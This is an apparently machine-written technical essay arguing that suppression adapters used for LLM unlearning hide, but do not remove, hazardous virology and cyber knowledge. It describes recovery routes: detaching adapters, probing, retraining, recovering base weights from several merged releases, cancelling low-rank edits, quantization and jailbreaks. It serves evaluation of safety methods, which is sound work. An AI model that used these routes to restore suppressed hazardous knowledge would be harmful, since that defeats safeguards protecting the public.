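# Why suppression adapters added after training leave hazardous knowledge in a model's base weights

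## Adapters, base weights and the difference between hiding and removing knowledge

A suppression adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains on top of a finished language model to stop it from showing chosen knowledge. The model's original parameters, called its base weights, don't change. Developers want this because a model trained on a large share of the internet's text learns about dangerous viruses and breaking into computer systems, and training a second model without that material is very expensive.

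Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on the biology questions of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and includes many questions about viruses. The model answered 64.5% correctly. After they added adapters to seven of its middle layers and trained only those adapters, the score fell to 37.0%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The whole edit sits in the adapters, so if a user downloads the model and loads it without them, every layer computes what it did before and the virology answers return. The user has not attacked the model in any meaningful sense. Wang and colleagues count easy reversal among the advantages of their design.

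### Where the knowledge sits

A language model is a long chain of matrix multiplications with some simple steps in between. During training, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual one, and adjusts the numbers in the matrices to make the correct token slightly more likely. Training on enough virology papers gives these numbers values that produce virology answers, but no fact has its own entry that a developer could look up and delete.

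Earlier work suggests that feed-forward networks, the blocks in each layer that process every token separately, are an important store of facts, so Wang and colleagues placed their adapters directly behind them. But the same parameters also support grammar, reasoning and many harmless facts. Removing one subject therefore tends to damage others, which makes adding an adapter look safer.

The usual addition is an adapter. Fichtl, Vladika and Groh (2024), in *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models*, describe the classic kind as small extra layers inside each layer of a large model. Training changes only these small layers and leaves the model's original weights frozen. Each added layer passes its input through nearly unchanged until training alters its behavior. Most adapters in their survey add new knowledge and store it themselves, so deleting one removes that knowledge,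 whereas deleting a suppression adapter restores access to knowledge that is still in the base weights.

The most widely used variant, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, does without extra layers. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, add a correction to the existing weight matrices instead:

W′ = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

W₀ is a matrix of base weights with d rows and k columns. B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. The constant α scales the correction. B starts as all zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. Training changes only A and B. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter adds 131,072 parameters to the original 16.8 million, or 0.8%.

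For an input x, the adapted layer returns W₀x + (α/r)·BAx, which is its original output plus a correction. This holds whether the correction teaches the model legal French or stops it from answering virology questions. In the second case, the base weights still carry out the computation that used to lead to the answer, and the adapter changes the result.

*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) uses this formula to make models forget, and it too lists as a practical benefit that switching the adapters off leaves the original model intact. LoRA is an odd tool for this purpose, because *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts among its advantages that it protects a model from forgetting by leaving the pretrained weights unchanged.

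### Suppression and removal

The name for this whole line of work is unlearning: any training meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. The data whose knowledge should go is the forget set, and the data on which the model should behave as before is the retain set. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the result should ideally be indistinguishable from a model retrained on the remaining data alone. Retraining is what everybody is trying to avoid paying for, so practical methods minimise a sum of two losses:

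L_forget + λ·L_retain

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, or as its internal state on that data moves away from its original state. The second is lower the more closely the model keeps its original behaviour on the retain set. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them.

This definition does not specify what must be "indistinguishable". Wang and colleagues ask that the unlearned model approximate the *output distributions* of the retrained one. An adapter could fully meet that standard while every hazardous fact remained in the base weights. They also warn that methods that only filter or rewrite prompts may leave the knowledge accessible because they don't change the model. Their own method also leaves the base weights unchanged. Their concern is clever prompting, and a prompt may slip past a filter but has to pass through an adapter. But if someone can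 remove the adapter, the warning applies equally to adapters.

The right comparison model also depends on what the developer wants to remove. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that a model that never saw the documents listed for removal may still predict their contents by generalising from similar ones. To remove a whole subject, such as hazardous virology, a developer should compare against a model that never trained on any example of it.

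*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) judges unlearning by the information left in the weights rather than by the model's outputs. Its example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which was 1948. Suppose the year had been 1949 and the training text had reflected this. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The test is limited to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. A suppression adapter fails it by construction, because the developer ends up with θ plus an adapter, and θ still contains as much information about the answer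 as before.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a model with billions of parameters, so a working definition has to use something measurable, and the natural choice is the effort needed to recover the knowledge. *Suppression* means that the knowledge no longer shows in the output but someone can recover it from the model with little effort. *Removal* means that recovering it takes about as much effort as teaching it to a model that never had it.

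Telling whether knowledge was hidden or removed requires a comparison with a model that never had it. Deeb and Roger note that the number of training steps a model takes to regain its accuracy does not settle the question by itself, since the same number might have been enough for a model that never had the knowledge. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) includes an experiment that makes this comparison with chess models. Some of the models learned a skill tied to positions where the king is in check, then lost it through further training of the model itself, not through an adapter. Others never received the training signal for that skill. When both groups were then given the signal, the models that had never received it needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill. This suggests that most of the "unlearned" models had lost much less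 of the skill than their play indicated.

With web text, the gap nearly disappeared. Models of 300 million parameters that had never been trained on subject–verb agreement needed between 0.8 and 2.7 times as many tokens as the others. This is probably because English grammar is easy to learn from almost any English text. If so, a model without that training is a poor baseline for grammar. Obscure laboratory knowledge should behave more like the chess skill, but that is a guess, and neither experiment involved hazardous material.

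A more practical version of the test fixes the amount of further training and measures how much knowledge returns. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained each of their models further on 512 text sequences from the missing subject, about half a million tokens, and took the best result each model reached. They compared these results with those of a model whose training data had been filtered for that subject. They note that with far more data even the filtered model would partly recover, because models can learn the subject from new text. Removal in this sense makes the knowledge harder to recover but can't guarantee that it stays out.

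The definition above measures the effort of relearning because removing knowledge offers little protection against misuse if anyone can restore it in an afternoon. This effort does not always track I(U(θ); Y). If someone cut every fact about a virus out of a model but left the surrounding knowledge in place, the model might relearn the facts quickly because the surrounding knowledge constrains them so tightly. The definition would then call this suppression, even though the facts had gone. Effort also comes in degrees, which suits the evidence. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the model's internal traces of the knowledge have weakened but not disappeared.

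### What a WMDP score measures

Most of the numbers in this field come from one benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had academics and technical consultants write four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions and answers would be a hazard, so the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge. As a check, they withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that scores on the proxy reflect dangerous knowledge.

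Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, but that a high score does not necessarily make a model dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to fail. For a suppressed model, it assumes that the knowledge is gone, which is the point in dispute. The test only records which of the four letters the model rates most probable. Li and colleagues recognized this problem and supplemented the questions with measurements inside the model.

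A score near 25% can also mean that the model is broken. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which trains the model itself, with no adapter, to do worse on the forget set. Zephyr-7B's score fell to 24.7% on the biology questions, but it also fell from 60.8% to 24.3% on MMLU, a broad exam in the same four-choice format, so the forgetting was not selective.

The method that Li and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, which also edits the model's own weights, did far better. They measured a drop in Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, though the model also lost introductory virology that a student might want. The adapters from the opening example lowered MMLU further, to 48.7%, and still left the biology score well above chance. A score like 29.3% shows that the model does little better than guessing when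 asked a question directly, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether the facts are still in the weights.

### Who can do what

How much this matters depends on what a person can access. Besides asking the model questions, someone with enough access could detach the adapter, probe the model or train it further. A probe is a small separate predictor trained to read a fact or property from a model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Li and colleagues trained a probe on half of the WMDP questions to pick among the four answer choices, then tested it on the other half.

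| Access | Detach | Probe | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a hosted model | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning through the host | No | No | Yes, on the host's terms |
| Holding the weights | Yes, if the adapter is separate | Yes | Yes |

Someone who queries a hosted model sees text and perhaps the probabilities behind it, and everything they type runs through the adapter. Their only remaining attack is clever prompting, which sometimes works. Deeb and Roger cite hand-written attacks that drew harmful information out of models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that edits the model's own weights. Even so, suppression is most useful against people who have only this kind of access.

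Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model by sending in examples on which the host trains it further. The customer never gets direct access to the weights, but the training may undo the suppression. Li and colleagues suggest that the host, which controls the order of these steps, run unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before serving the model.

Anyone who has the weights can remove the adapter, probe the model for the suppressed knowledge, or retrain it to recover that knowledge, with no time limit and no monitoring. Removing the adapter is the easiest of these, and the developer can prevent it by adding the adapter's update to the base weights and releasing only the merged weights. Probing and retraining remain possible after the merge.

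An adapter that is easy to detach is convenient for whoever hosts the model. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users the unlearned model and approved users, such as virology researchers, the unrestricted original. With a suppression adapter, the host can serve both groups from one set of base weights by turning the adapter on for the public and off for approved users. But if the developer publishes the base weights and the adapter as separate files, anyone who downloads them can decide whether to use the adapter.

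## How a suppression adapter is trained, and why detaching it restores the model

Leaving out a suppression adapter brings back the original model exactly, however well the adapter hid the knowledge, because of how developers train it.

### One training step

The developer first freezes the base weights and attaches an adapter that initially has no effect. In LoRA, this means starting B at zero and A at random values. If both started at zero, training would stall, because the gradient for each matrix contains the other as a factor. Some adapters instead multiply a layer's output h by a matrix U, which starts as the identity matrix, U = I, so that h is unchanged.

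Each training step takes some text from the forget set and some from the retain set, runs both through the model with the adapter attached, and computes L_forget + λ·L_retain. The program then works out how a small change in each adapter parameter would alter that sum. Datta and Alam (2025), in *Erase to Retain*, trained LoRA adapters to make medical image models forget, and they write the update as

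θ ← θ,  φ ← φ − η∇L

Here θ is the base weights, φ the adapter's parameters, η the step size and ∇L the gradient of the loss with respect to φ. In their network, φ makes up 0.74 million of the 25.17 million parameters. The first half of the formula shows that θ stays unchanged after any number of steps, so detaching the adapter restores the original model.

### What the forget loss rewards

Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. The bluntest choice is gradient ascent, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) lists among the most widely used. It lowers the probability p that the model gives to the original text y after the prompt x:

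L_GA = log p(y | x)

This loss is −0.1 when the answer's probability is 0.9 and −6.9 when it is 0.001, and it has no lower bound. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability after the answer is already very unlikely, which damages the rest of the model's behaviour. Adding a retain term helps limit this damage. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) uses a weighted version that subtracts the prediction error on forget text from the error on retain text, with one batch of each per step.

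Entropy maximisation, or MaxEnt, makes the model unsure instead of wrong. The entropy H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every token v in the vocabulary, is largest when all tokens are equally likely. The loss is the negative of its average over the N token positions of the forget text:

L_MaxEnt = −(1/N) Σ H(p_t)

This does have a floor, −log V for a vocabulary of V tokens. But the loss keeps pushing on tokens that are already close to random, which disturbs the rest of the model for little gain. In BLADE, the LoRA method from the previous section, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues therefore stop early:

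L_forget = (1/N) Σ max(0, τ·log V − H(p_t))

Once a token's entropy reaches the fraction τ of the maximum, its gradient is zero. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an illustrative τ of 0.8, a position stops contributing to the gradient once its prediction is as uncertain as an equal chance among about 4,000 tokens.

RMU works on the model's internal activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes its target as a fixed random vector c·u, where u has length 1 and c sets how long the target is. With z(x) for the activation at a chosen layer, the full loss is

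L_RMU = E‖z(x_f) − c·u‖² + β·E‖z(x_r) − z_base(x_r)‖²

where E is an average over the data. The first term drags the activations for forget text x_f towards the random vector, and the second holds the activations for retain text x_r at their original values. The later layers then receive something close to noise in place of a virology question. As *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains, the gradient also runs backwards from the chosen layer, so the trainable parameters may sit in earlier layers. RMU normally edits the model's own weights, but nothing in the loss requires that, and a developer can use it to train an adapter.

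The last common choice is to train towards a replacement answer, such as a refusal:

L_refuse = −log p(y_refusal | x)

*LUNE* (2025) takes a related approach, training LoRA adapters on negative examples. Wang and colleagues object that training toward one fixed refusal may teach a model to suppress its answers without removing the knowledge. They also show that this training can produce broken output. When asked for two books by an invented author, a model trained this way answered "I'm sorry sorry sorry". They left such methods out of their WMDP comparison because the WMDP forget data consists of plain documents, while training a refusal requires questions to refuse.

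The objection about surface suppression applies more widely than they suggest, because all of these losses depend only on what the model computes while the adapter is attached. RMU's loss uses internal activations, which a refusal loss does not, but none of these losses has a term that penalizes the base weights for still being able to produce the answer without the adapter. Even if one did, training could not reduce that penalty, because it cannot change θ.

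### Why the retain loss favours small, local changes

A common retain loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here between the original model's predictions and the adapted model's. At the start of training the two models are identical, so this loss is zero. Zero is also its minimum, so its gradient vanishes too. For a small change δ to a layer's effective weights, the two losses therefore behave differently:

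L_forget ≈ constant + g·δ,  L_retain ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

The vector g is the gradient of the forget loss. The Fisher information matrix F measures how sensitive the predictions on retain text are to each direction of change. Minimising the weighted sum gives δ = −(1/λ)F⁻¹g when F is invertible. If two directions help forgetting equally but the predictions on retain text are 100 times as sensitive to one, the solution moves 100 times as far along the other.

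So training favors changes that barely affect the retain loss. Scrambling everything the model has learned about viruses would also disturb general biology and probably much else, which would raise the retain loss. Diverting the computation on virology prompts, late enough in the network that little else depends on it, achieves the same forget loss with a smaller increase in retain loss. This argument also applies to methods that edit all the weights, which is one reason to suspect that they often suppress knowledge as well. But it is a local approximation that holds only for small changes to the weights, and a large enough forget loss can cause much larger ones.

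An adapter's small size does not by itself prevent damage to other knowledge. *LUNE* attributes its reduced drift to freezing the base weights and keeping the updates low-rank, but low rank limits only how many directions an update can use, not how far it goes in each. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained all the methods they compared through adapters only. They used TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about invented authors, on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned them. Gradient ascent on some of the authors cut accuracy on the *other* authors by 47 percentage points, even though the base weights were frozen throughout. Adding an ordinary prediction loss on retain text reduced that drop to 2 points. Adding a KL loss reduced it only to 46 points, so not every retain loss has the effect the formula above predicts.

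Their own method acts on attention, which determines how much weight a model gives earlier tokens when it processes the current one. They compute target attention maps that give less weight to the tokens carrying the facts, then train about 12 million adapter parameters so that the model's attention matches those maps. On retain text, they train the adapters to strengthen attention to important tokens. The model forgets through a very local change, giving less attention to the name or the profession in the question.

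BLADE, a method from Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, enforces the retain side more strictly. It first runs several training steps on retain text alone, to repair any damage, and then takes one small forgetting step. If the retain loss exceeds a set budget, its penalty weight rises quickly and comes down slowly afterwards. BLADE reduced the verbatim memorisation score to 0.000 on the Harry Potter part of MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting real books and news. That score is for the model with its adapters on, and training did not change the frozen weights that had memorised the text.

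*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) measured the size of the LoRA updates in each layer of vision-language models and found disproportionately large updates in the late layers, 24 to 31. The paper interprets this as unlearning that acts on the final decision and leaves the early features alone. Update size is weak evidence for that, because a small change in an early layer can have large effects in later ones.

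Wang and colleagues found that their adapter worked better in the middle layers than in the early or late ones. They tested the three placements on TOFU in Phi-1.5B, a small language model, and measured how closely its answers overlapped with the original ones. Overlap should be low on the forget set, which covers the authors the model is meant to forget, and high on the retain set, which covers the others. With the adapter in the middle layers, overlap was 0.32 on the forget set and 0.92 on the retain set. In the late layers it was 0.66 and 0.92, so the model had forgotten much less. In the early layers it was 0.39 and 0.67, because the disturbance spread through every later layer.

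### UUE, an adapter with a closed-form solution

Wang and colleagues' method, UUE (untargeted unlearning via null-space-guided editing), is a good example to work through because the adapter is a single matrix per layer and a formula gives its best value.

In each chosen layer, the adapter replaces the feed-forward network's output h with Uh. The developer runs the forget text through the model and collects the h vectors, one column per token, in a matrix H_F. The developer builds a matrix H_R from the retain text in the same way.

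Wang and colleagues next compute the training target. For every token in the forget set, they use gradient descent to find a vector that, when added to h, makes the model *more* confident in the original answer. They collect these vectors in A_F and use the exact opposite, −A_F, as the target. Because this target is a fixed point, the loss has a minimum. Moving as far from A_F as possible would give a loss with no minimum, which is also the defect of gradient ascent.

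To protect the retain data, the method finds directions along which the retain outputs have only small components. These are the eigenvectors of H_R·H_Rᵀ whose eigenvalues lie below a threshold γ, because each eigenvalue equals the sum of the squared components of all retain outputs along its eigenvector. Let N be the matrix that projects a vector onto these directions. The update E to the adapter must satisfy E = EN, which means that it responds only to the part of its input lying in them. The total change to the retain outputs is then at most √γ·‖E‖, so a lower threshold gives tighter protection.

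Starting from U = I, the problem is to minimise

‖(I + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ₁‖E‖²  subject to E = EN

This is quadratic in E, and setting its derivative to zero gives

E = −(H_F + A_F)H_FᵀN(H_F H_FᵀN + λ₁I)⁻¹

The λ₁ term keeps the update from growing too large and guarantees that the inverse exists. The adapter itself needs no training loop, and this last step took only 5.5% of the running time in the TOFU test. A low-rank variant, UUE-L, factors E as QPN and trains Q and P by gradient descent, with Q starting at zero as B does in LoRA.

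The constraint that protects the retain data also limits the forgetting. Since E = EN, the change to any forget output h is E·N·h. If h has no component in the near-null directions, N·h is zero and no choice of E can change h. The adapter therefore doesn't alter knowledge that the model represents in the same directions as ordinary text, even while the adapter is on. Raising γ makes more directions available, but on TOFU, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 left forgetting almost unchanged and lowered the model's general score from 0.520 to 0.504.

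This limit may partly explain why UUE lowers Zephyr-7B's biology score only to 37.0%, though Wang and colleagues don't test this. The cybersecurity score fell from 44.5% to 33.8%. UUE-L lowered both scores slightly further, to 35.8% and 33.1%. More disappointingly, MMLU fell to 48.7% despite the protected directions. The method only protects directions that appear in the retain sample, and for WMDP that sample came from Wikipedia text. With Yi-34B-Chat, a larger model, biology fell from 75.3% to 45.2% while MMLU lost less than two points.

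Wang and colleagues report that UUE beats RMU on Zephyr-7B, where their run of RMU scored 40.9% on biology and 42.4% on MMLU. Another group, discussed below, measured 30.4% and 56.1% for RMU on the same model, both better than UUE's scores. UUE's reported advantage probably depends more on how each group tuned RMU than on UUE itself.

For the TOFU benchmark, Wang and colleagues use a reference model that was not trained on the authors to be forgotten. In the Phi-1.5B test, its answers about them still have an overlap of 0.44 with the true ones, since some of the wording is guessable. With UUE the overlap is only 0.32, and some answers are garbled, such as "I can't reliably the birthplace." A model that had lost the facts would presumably match the reference model's overlap. UUE instead pushes the answers away from the original ones, as one would expect from a target of −A_F.

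### Gates on single neurons

An adapter can be smaller still. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, freeze the whole model and attach gates to about 1% of the neurons in each feed-forward network. A gate γ_i between 0 and 1 multiplies its neuron's activation a_i:

a_i → (1 − γ_i)·a_i

At γ_i = 0 the neuron works as before, and at γ_i = 1 its output is zero. This γ is unrelated to the threshold in UUE. A model of about seven billion parameters needs only 3,500 to 4,600 gates. The loss combines gradient ascent on selected tokens, a KL term that preserves the original predictions on other text, and a penalty on the sum of the gates that keeps most of them near zero. Because a gate can at most reduce a neuron's output to zero, gradient ascent can't diverge here as it does with unrestricted weights.

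On Zephyr-7B, the gates lowered the biology score from 63.4% to 24.8%, cybersecurity from 45.8% to 24.6% and chemistry from 48.6% to 23.9%, while MMLU fell from 58.6% to 57.7%. By these numbers, the gates are a far better suppression adapter than UUE. However, the results come from three runs by the method's inventors, who have not released their code, so they need replication. Jailbreaks also recovered up to 38.4% of the target behaviour with the gates on, by the paper's own measure.

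The method picks neurons by finding claims that the model makes without support from trusted documents, then tracing which neurons contributed most to them. But most of the hazardous knowledge in WMDP is correct, and Zhang and colleagues concede that an outside policy must specify which accurate content to remove.

One of the control experiments suggests that the choice of neurons matters less than one might expect. Putting the gates on randomly selected neurons still lowered the average score over the three WMDP subjects from 52.6% to 30.1%, compared with 24.4% for the traced neurons. MMLU was 56.9%. A random 1% of neurons is unlikely to store most of the model's virology. More likely, the route from a question to its answer passes through so many neurons that training can block it almost anywhere. If so, a successful block is poor evidence that the method has located the knowledge.

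### On, at half strength, and off

A developer can also weaken an adapter by multiplying its correction by a strength s, so that a LoRA layer computes W₀x + s·(α/r)BAx and a UUE layer computes (I + sE)h. At s = 1 the adapter works as trained, and at s = 0 it has no effect.

For example, suppose a layer's output is two-dimensional: (1, 0) for retain text and (1, 1) for a virology question. Retain data uses only the first direction, so N keeps the second. If we skip the step that strengthens the original answer, the target for the virology question is (−1, −1). With a negligibly small λ₁, the closed-form solution is then the matrix with rows (0, −2) and (0, −2). This matrix gives a correction of (−2, −2) for the virology question and zero for retain text.

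Suppose the frozen layers that follow add the two coordinates, and the model picks the right answer over a wrong one with probability 1/(1 + e^−(h₁+h₂)). The forget set also includes a second virology question, with output (2, 0).

| Input | Off (s = 0) | Half (s = 0.5) | On (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain text | (1, 0), 73% | (1, 0), 73% | (1, 0), 73% |
| Virology question 1 | (1, 1), 88% | (0, 0), 50% | (−1, −1), 12% |
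| Virology question 2 | (2, 0), 88% | (2, 0), 88% | (2, 0), 88% |

At half strength, the model guesses on the first question. At full strength, it does worse than guessing, which requires information about the right answer. Similarly, scoring below the reference model on TOFU requires information about the forgotten material. The second question has no component in the permitted direction, so the adapter doesn't suppress it at any strength. With the adapter off, the model is back at 88% on the first question, because the later layers, which were never changed, receive (1, 1) again.

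In this example the output changes linearly with s. Real models have many adapted layers with nonlinear steps between them, and their behaviour can change more abruptly. *ForgetMe* (2025) varied the strength of a LoRA adapter that made an image generator forget chosen content. On cat pictures, its score for selective forgetting was 0.16 at a strength of 0.1, 0.15 at 0.5, 0.35 at 0.7, 0.85 at 0.9 and 0.91 at full strength, so the adapter hardly had any effect at half strength. For birds and dogs, the score peaked at a strength of 0.9 and then fell slightly.

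### Why the restoration is exact

With every adapter off, the first layer receives the same input as in the original model and applies the same weights, so it returns the same output. The second layer therefore also receives its original input, and so on up to the last layer, so the model's output matches the original's for every possible prompt. This follows from how these systems are built, so no experiment is needed to establish it.

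It also means that the results tables in this literature already contain the scores after detaching, in the baseline row for the original model. In the table below, each pair gives the score with the adapter on, then the score with it off, in percent.

| Adapter | Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UUE (Wang and colleagues) | Phi-1.5B | 40.5 → 53.3 | 28.3 → 33.4 | 41.6 → 43.9 |
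| UUE (Wang and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B | 37.0 → 64.5 | 33.8 → 44.5 | 48.7 → 60.8 |
| UUE (Wang and colleagues) | Yi-34B-Chat | 45.2 → 75.3 | 27.4 → 49.7 | 71.0 → 72.6 |
| Gates (Zhang and colleagues) | Zephyr-7B | 24.8 → 63.4 | 24.6 → 45.8 | 57.7 → 58.6 |

The gates suppress far more than UUE does on Zephyr-7B, but detaching either one completely undoes its effect. The same would be true of an adapter that held WMDP accuracy at 25% against every prompt and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, because better training changes only what the adapter does while it is attached. Zhang and colleagues needed 2.7 hours on eight data-centre GPUs for each WMDP run. Undoing the result means setting a few thousand gates to zero, which requires no training, no forget data and no knowledge of what the gates suppress. This makes it a very clear case of suppression as defined by recovery effort.

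Zhang and colleagues ran one experiment similar to detaching the adapter. They copied the base model's activations back into the gated neurons, which restored 62.8% of the target behaviour, compared with 8.7% for an equal number of other neurons in the same layers. The argument above implies that copying the activations into every gated neuron at every position would restore all of the behaviour, so they presumably copied only some.

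Toufikuzzaman and colleagues openly value being able to detach the adapter, because it simplifies rollback, debugging and later requests to forget or retain something. Datta and Alam list "model reversion via removal of LoRA adapters" among the advantages of their method, but also write that the forgotten lesions are "irreversibly removed from the adapted model". The two claims are compatible only if "the adapted model" means the base weights and the adapter together, and nobody is allowed to separate them. That may be a reasonable assumption for a hospital that runs the model on its own machines, but "irreversibly removed" is wrong as a description of what the network has stored.

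Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly only if training changed nothing else. Datta and Alam mention a second phase, after the forgetting, that refines only the network's head, the part that produces the final output. Their formula implies that this phase updates only LoRA parameters attached to the head, in which case the restoration is exact. If it instead updates the head's own weights, removing the LoRA adapters gives back the original network with a slightly different head.

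The effect of removing an adapter also depends on where the knowledge was stored. In *MAAT*, Yagnik, Gaur and colleagues (2026) also freeze the base weights and keep the adapter separate, but they first teach the model the test facts through that adapter, then try to unlearn some of them there. One of their comparison methods subtracts the whole adapter. On a three-billion-parameter Llama model, this removed 99.8% of the answers to be forgotten, along with nearly all of those the model was supposed to keep. Subtracting the adapter had returned the model to its state before it learned the facts.

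## What changes when the adapter is merged into the weights

Detaching an adapter only works if it arrives as a separate part. A developer can instead add its correction to the base weights and release only the sum:

W₁ = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Merging the adapter produces one ordinary set of weights, with no separate adapter file. The model runs slightly faster because its layers no longer compute the adapter's correction separately. However, a host can no longer turn off the suppression for approved virologists, so it has to keep a second full copy of the model for them.

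Other kinds of adapter merge just as easily. UUE multiplies a feed-forward network's output by a matrix U, so the developer can merge it by multiplying the network's last weight matrix by U. To merge the gates on single neurons, the developer scales the weights that carry neuron i's output by 1 − γ_i. At γ_i = 1 these weights become zero, so here merging does destroy the original weights. But gates on random neurons worked nearly as well, so the destroyed weights probably held little of the hazardous knowledge.

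Merging a LoRA adapter leaves most of what each weight matrix does unchanged. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank-16 adapter, the merged matrix W₁ gives the same output as the base matrix W₀ for every input x with Ax = 0, where A is the adapter matrix applied first to the input. Since A has only 16 rows, these inputs form a subspace of at least 4,080 dimensions. Training selects the remaining directions for their effect on virology questions, so the merged model still suppresses the answers. Its outputs match those of the base model with the adapter attached, apart from tiny numerical errors, and it gets the same benchmark scores. Merging therefore can't remove more knowledge than attaching the adapter does. It can only make the original weights harder to recover, and how much harder depends on what else the developer has published.

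### Getting the base weights back

Merging provides no protection if the original model is already public. This is the case in most of the research described so far, since anyone can download Zephyr-7B as it was before unlearning. It is also the case when a developer releases a model, later discovers that it contains hazardous knowledge about viruses, and publishes a suppressed version.

Merging does help if the developer has kept the base weights secret and released a single merged model. A released 4096 by 4096 matrix, W₁, gives the user 16.8 million known numbers. The original matrix, W₀, has as many unknown numbers, and a rank-16 correction adds about 131,000 more. Infinitely many pairs of a base matrix and a correction add up to W₁, so W₁ alone doesn't determine W₀.

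This protection weakens if the developer releases several merged models with the same secret base, such as versions for different customers. Each further release adds 16.8 million known numbers but only 131,000 unknowns, because the base doesn't change. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) presents a working method for finding one shared matrix from which every released matrix differs only by a low-rank correction. The method works without training data and without running the model.

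Five merged models were enough to recover the original weights of an image classifier and of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from an online marketplace where users share them. On a standard measure of how different two images look, the fine-tuned models scored 0.514 against the original, while the recovered model scored 0.009. The language model Mistral-7B required 12 merged models after ordinary fine-tuning and 8 after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers people prefer. After preference training, the typical squared error per weight was around 10⁻²² for the recovered model, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for the fine-tuned models, and the recovered model gave nearly the same answers as the original.

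Horwitz and colleagues report a recovery time of under five minutes for Mistral-7B on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. Judged by the effort needed to recover it, any knowledge hidden this way is merely suppressed. None of their adapters was trained for unlearning, but merging a suppression adapter also produces weights of the form W₀ + BA. The method requires the correction, BA, to have low rank, whatever its purpose. They left models with fully retrained weights as an open and probably harder problem.

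They know of no defence, and a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. In 2024 they knew of no family of foundation models released as several merged versions of the same base, so the danger lay in future releases. A developer can avoid it by releasing only one merged model per base. This is harder than it sounds, because releasing an update with an improved suppression adapter merged into the same base counts as another release.

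### Cancelling the edit without the original

A user may not need the exact base weights to restore much of the original behaviour. If an edit acts mainly along one direction, cancelling that direction could be enough.

LUNAR, an unlearning method from 2025, retrains one matrix in one layer so that the model responds "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. It edits the model's own weights directly but leaves a trace similar to that of a merged adapter. An independent researcher used it to make Llama-2-7B forget a set of fictional legal contracts, then compared the weights before and after. The difference was close to rank one, and cancelling its main direction raised accuracy on the forgotten contracts from about 0.05 to 1.00.

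This test used the original weights to find the direction, and anyone who has those weights can simply load them. The test is useful as a diagnosis because it showed that every tested fact was still in the model and that a single direction kept those facts out of the output.

The researcher then tried it without the original weights or knowledge of which layer LUNAR had changed. An estimate based only on the unlearned model's activations had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the true direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Cancelling the estimated direction brought accuracy to 0.45. Stronger corrections produced garbage, and weaker ones produced plausible but wrong answers. Further training of the unlearned model brought accuracy to 0.60, mostly through changes in earlier layers that bypassed the edited matrix.

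Without the original weights, recovery was substantial but far from complete. It would probably be even harder with a merged LoRA adapter, which usually changes several directions in each of many matrices across many layers. Invented contracts are also a narrower kind of knowledge than virology. An edit like LUNAR's hardly lowers I(U(θ); Y), but the effort of recovery may vary greatly with how widely the edit is spread.

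### Rounding the edit away

Some recovery happens by accident. Many people who download a large model store its weights in 4 or 8 bits each instead of 16, so that it fits on a smaller machine. This kind of compression, quantization, rounds every weight w to the nearest point on a grid with N bits:

Q(w) = Δ·round(w/Δ),  Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

The maximum runs over a group of weights that share one grid, and Δ is the distance between grid points. Suppose Δ is 0.1 and unlearning changed a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both values round to 0.3, so the edit is lost. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes Δ 16 times as large, so many more edits are lost.

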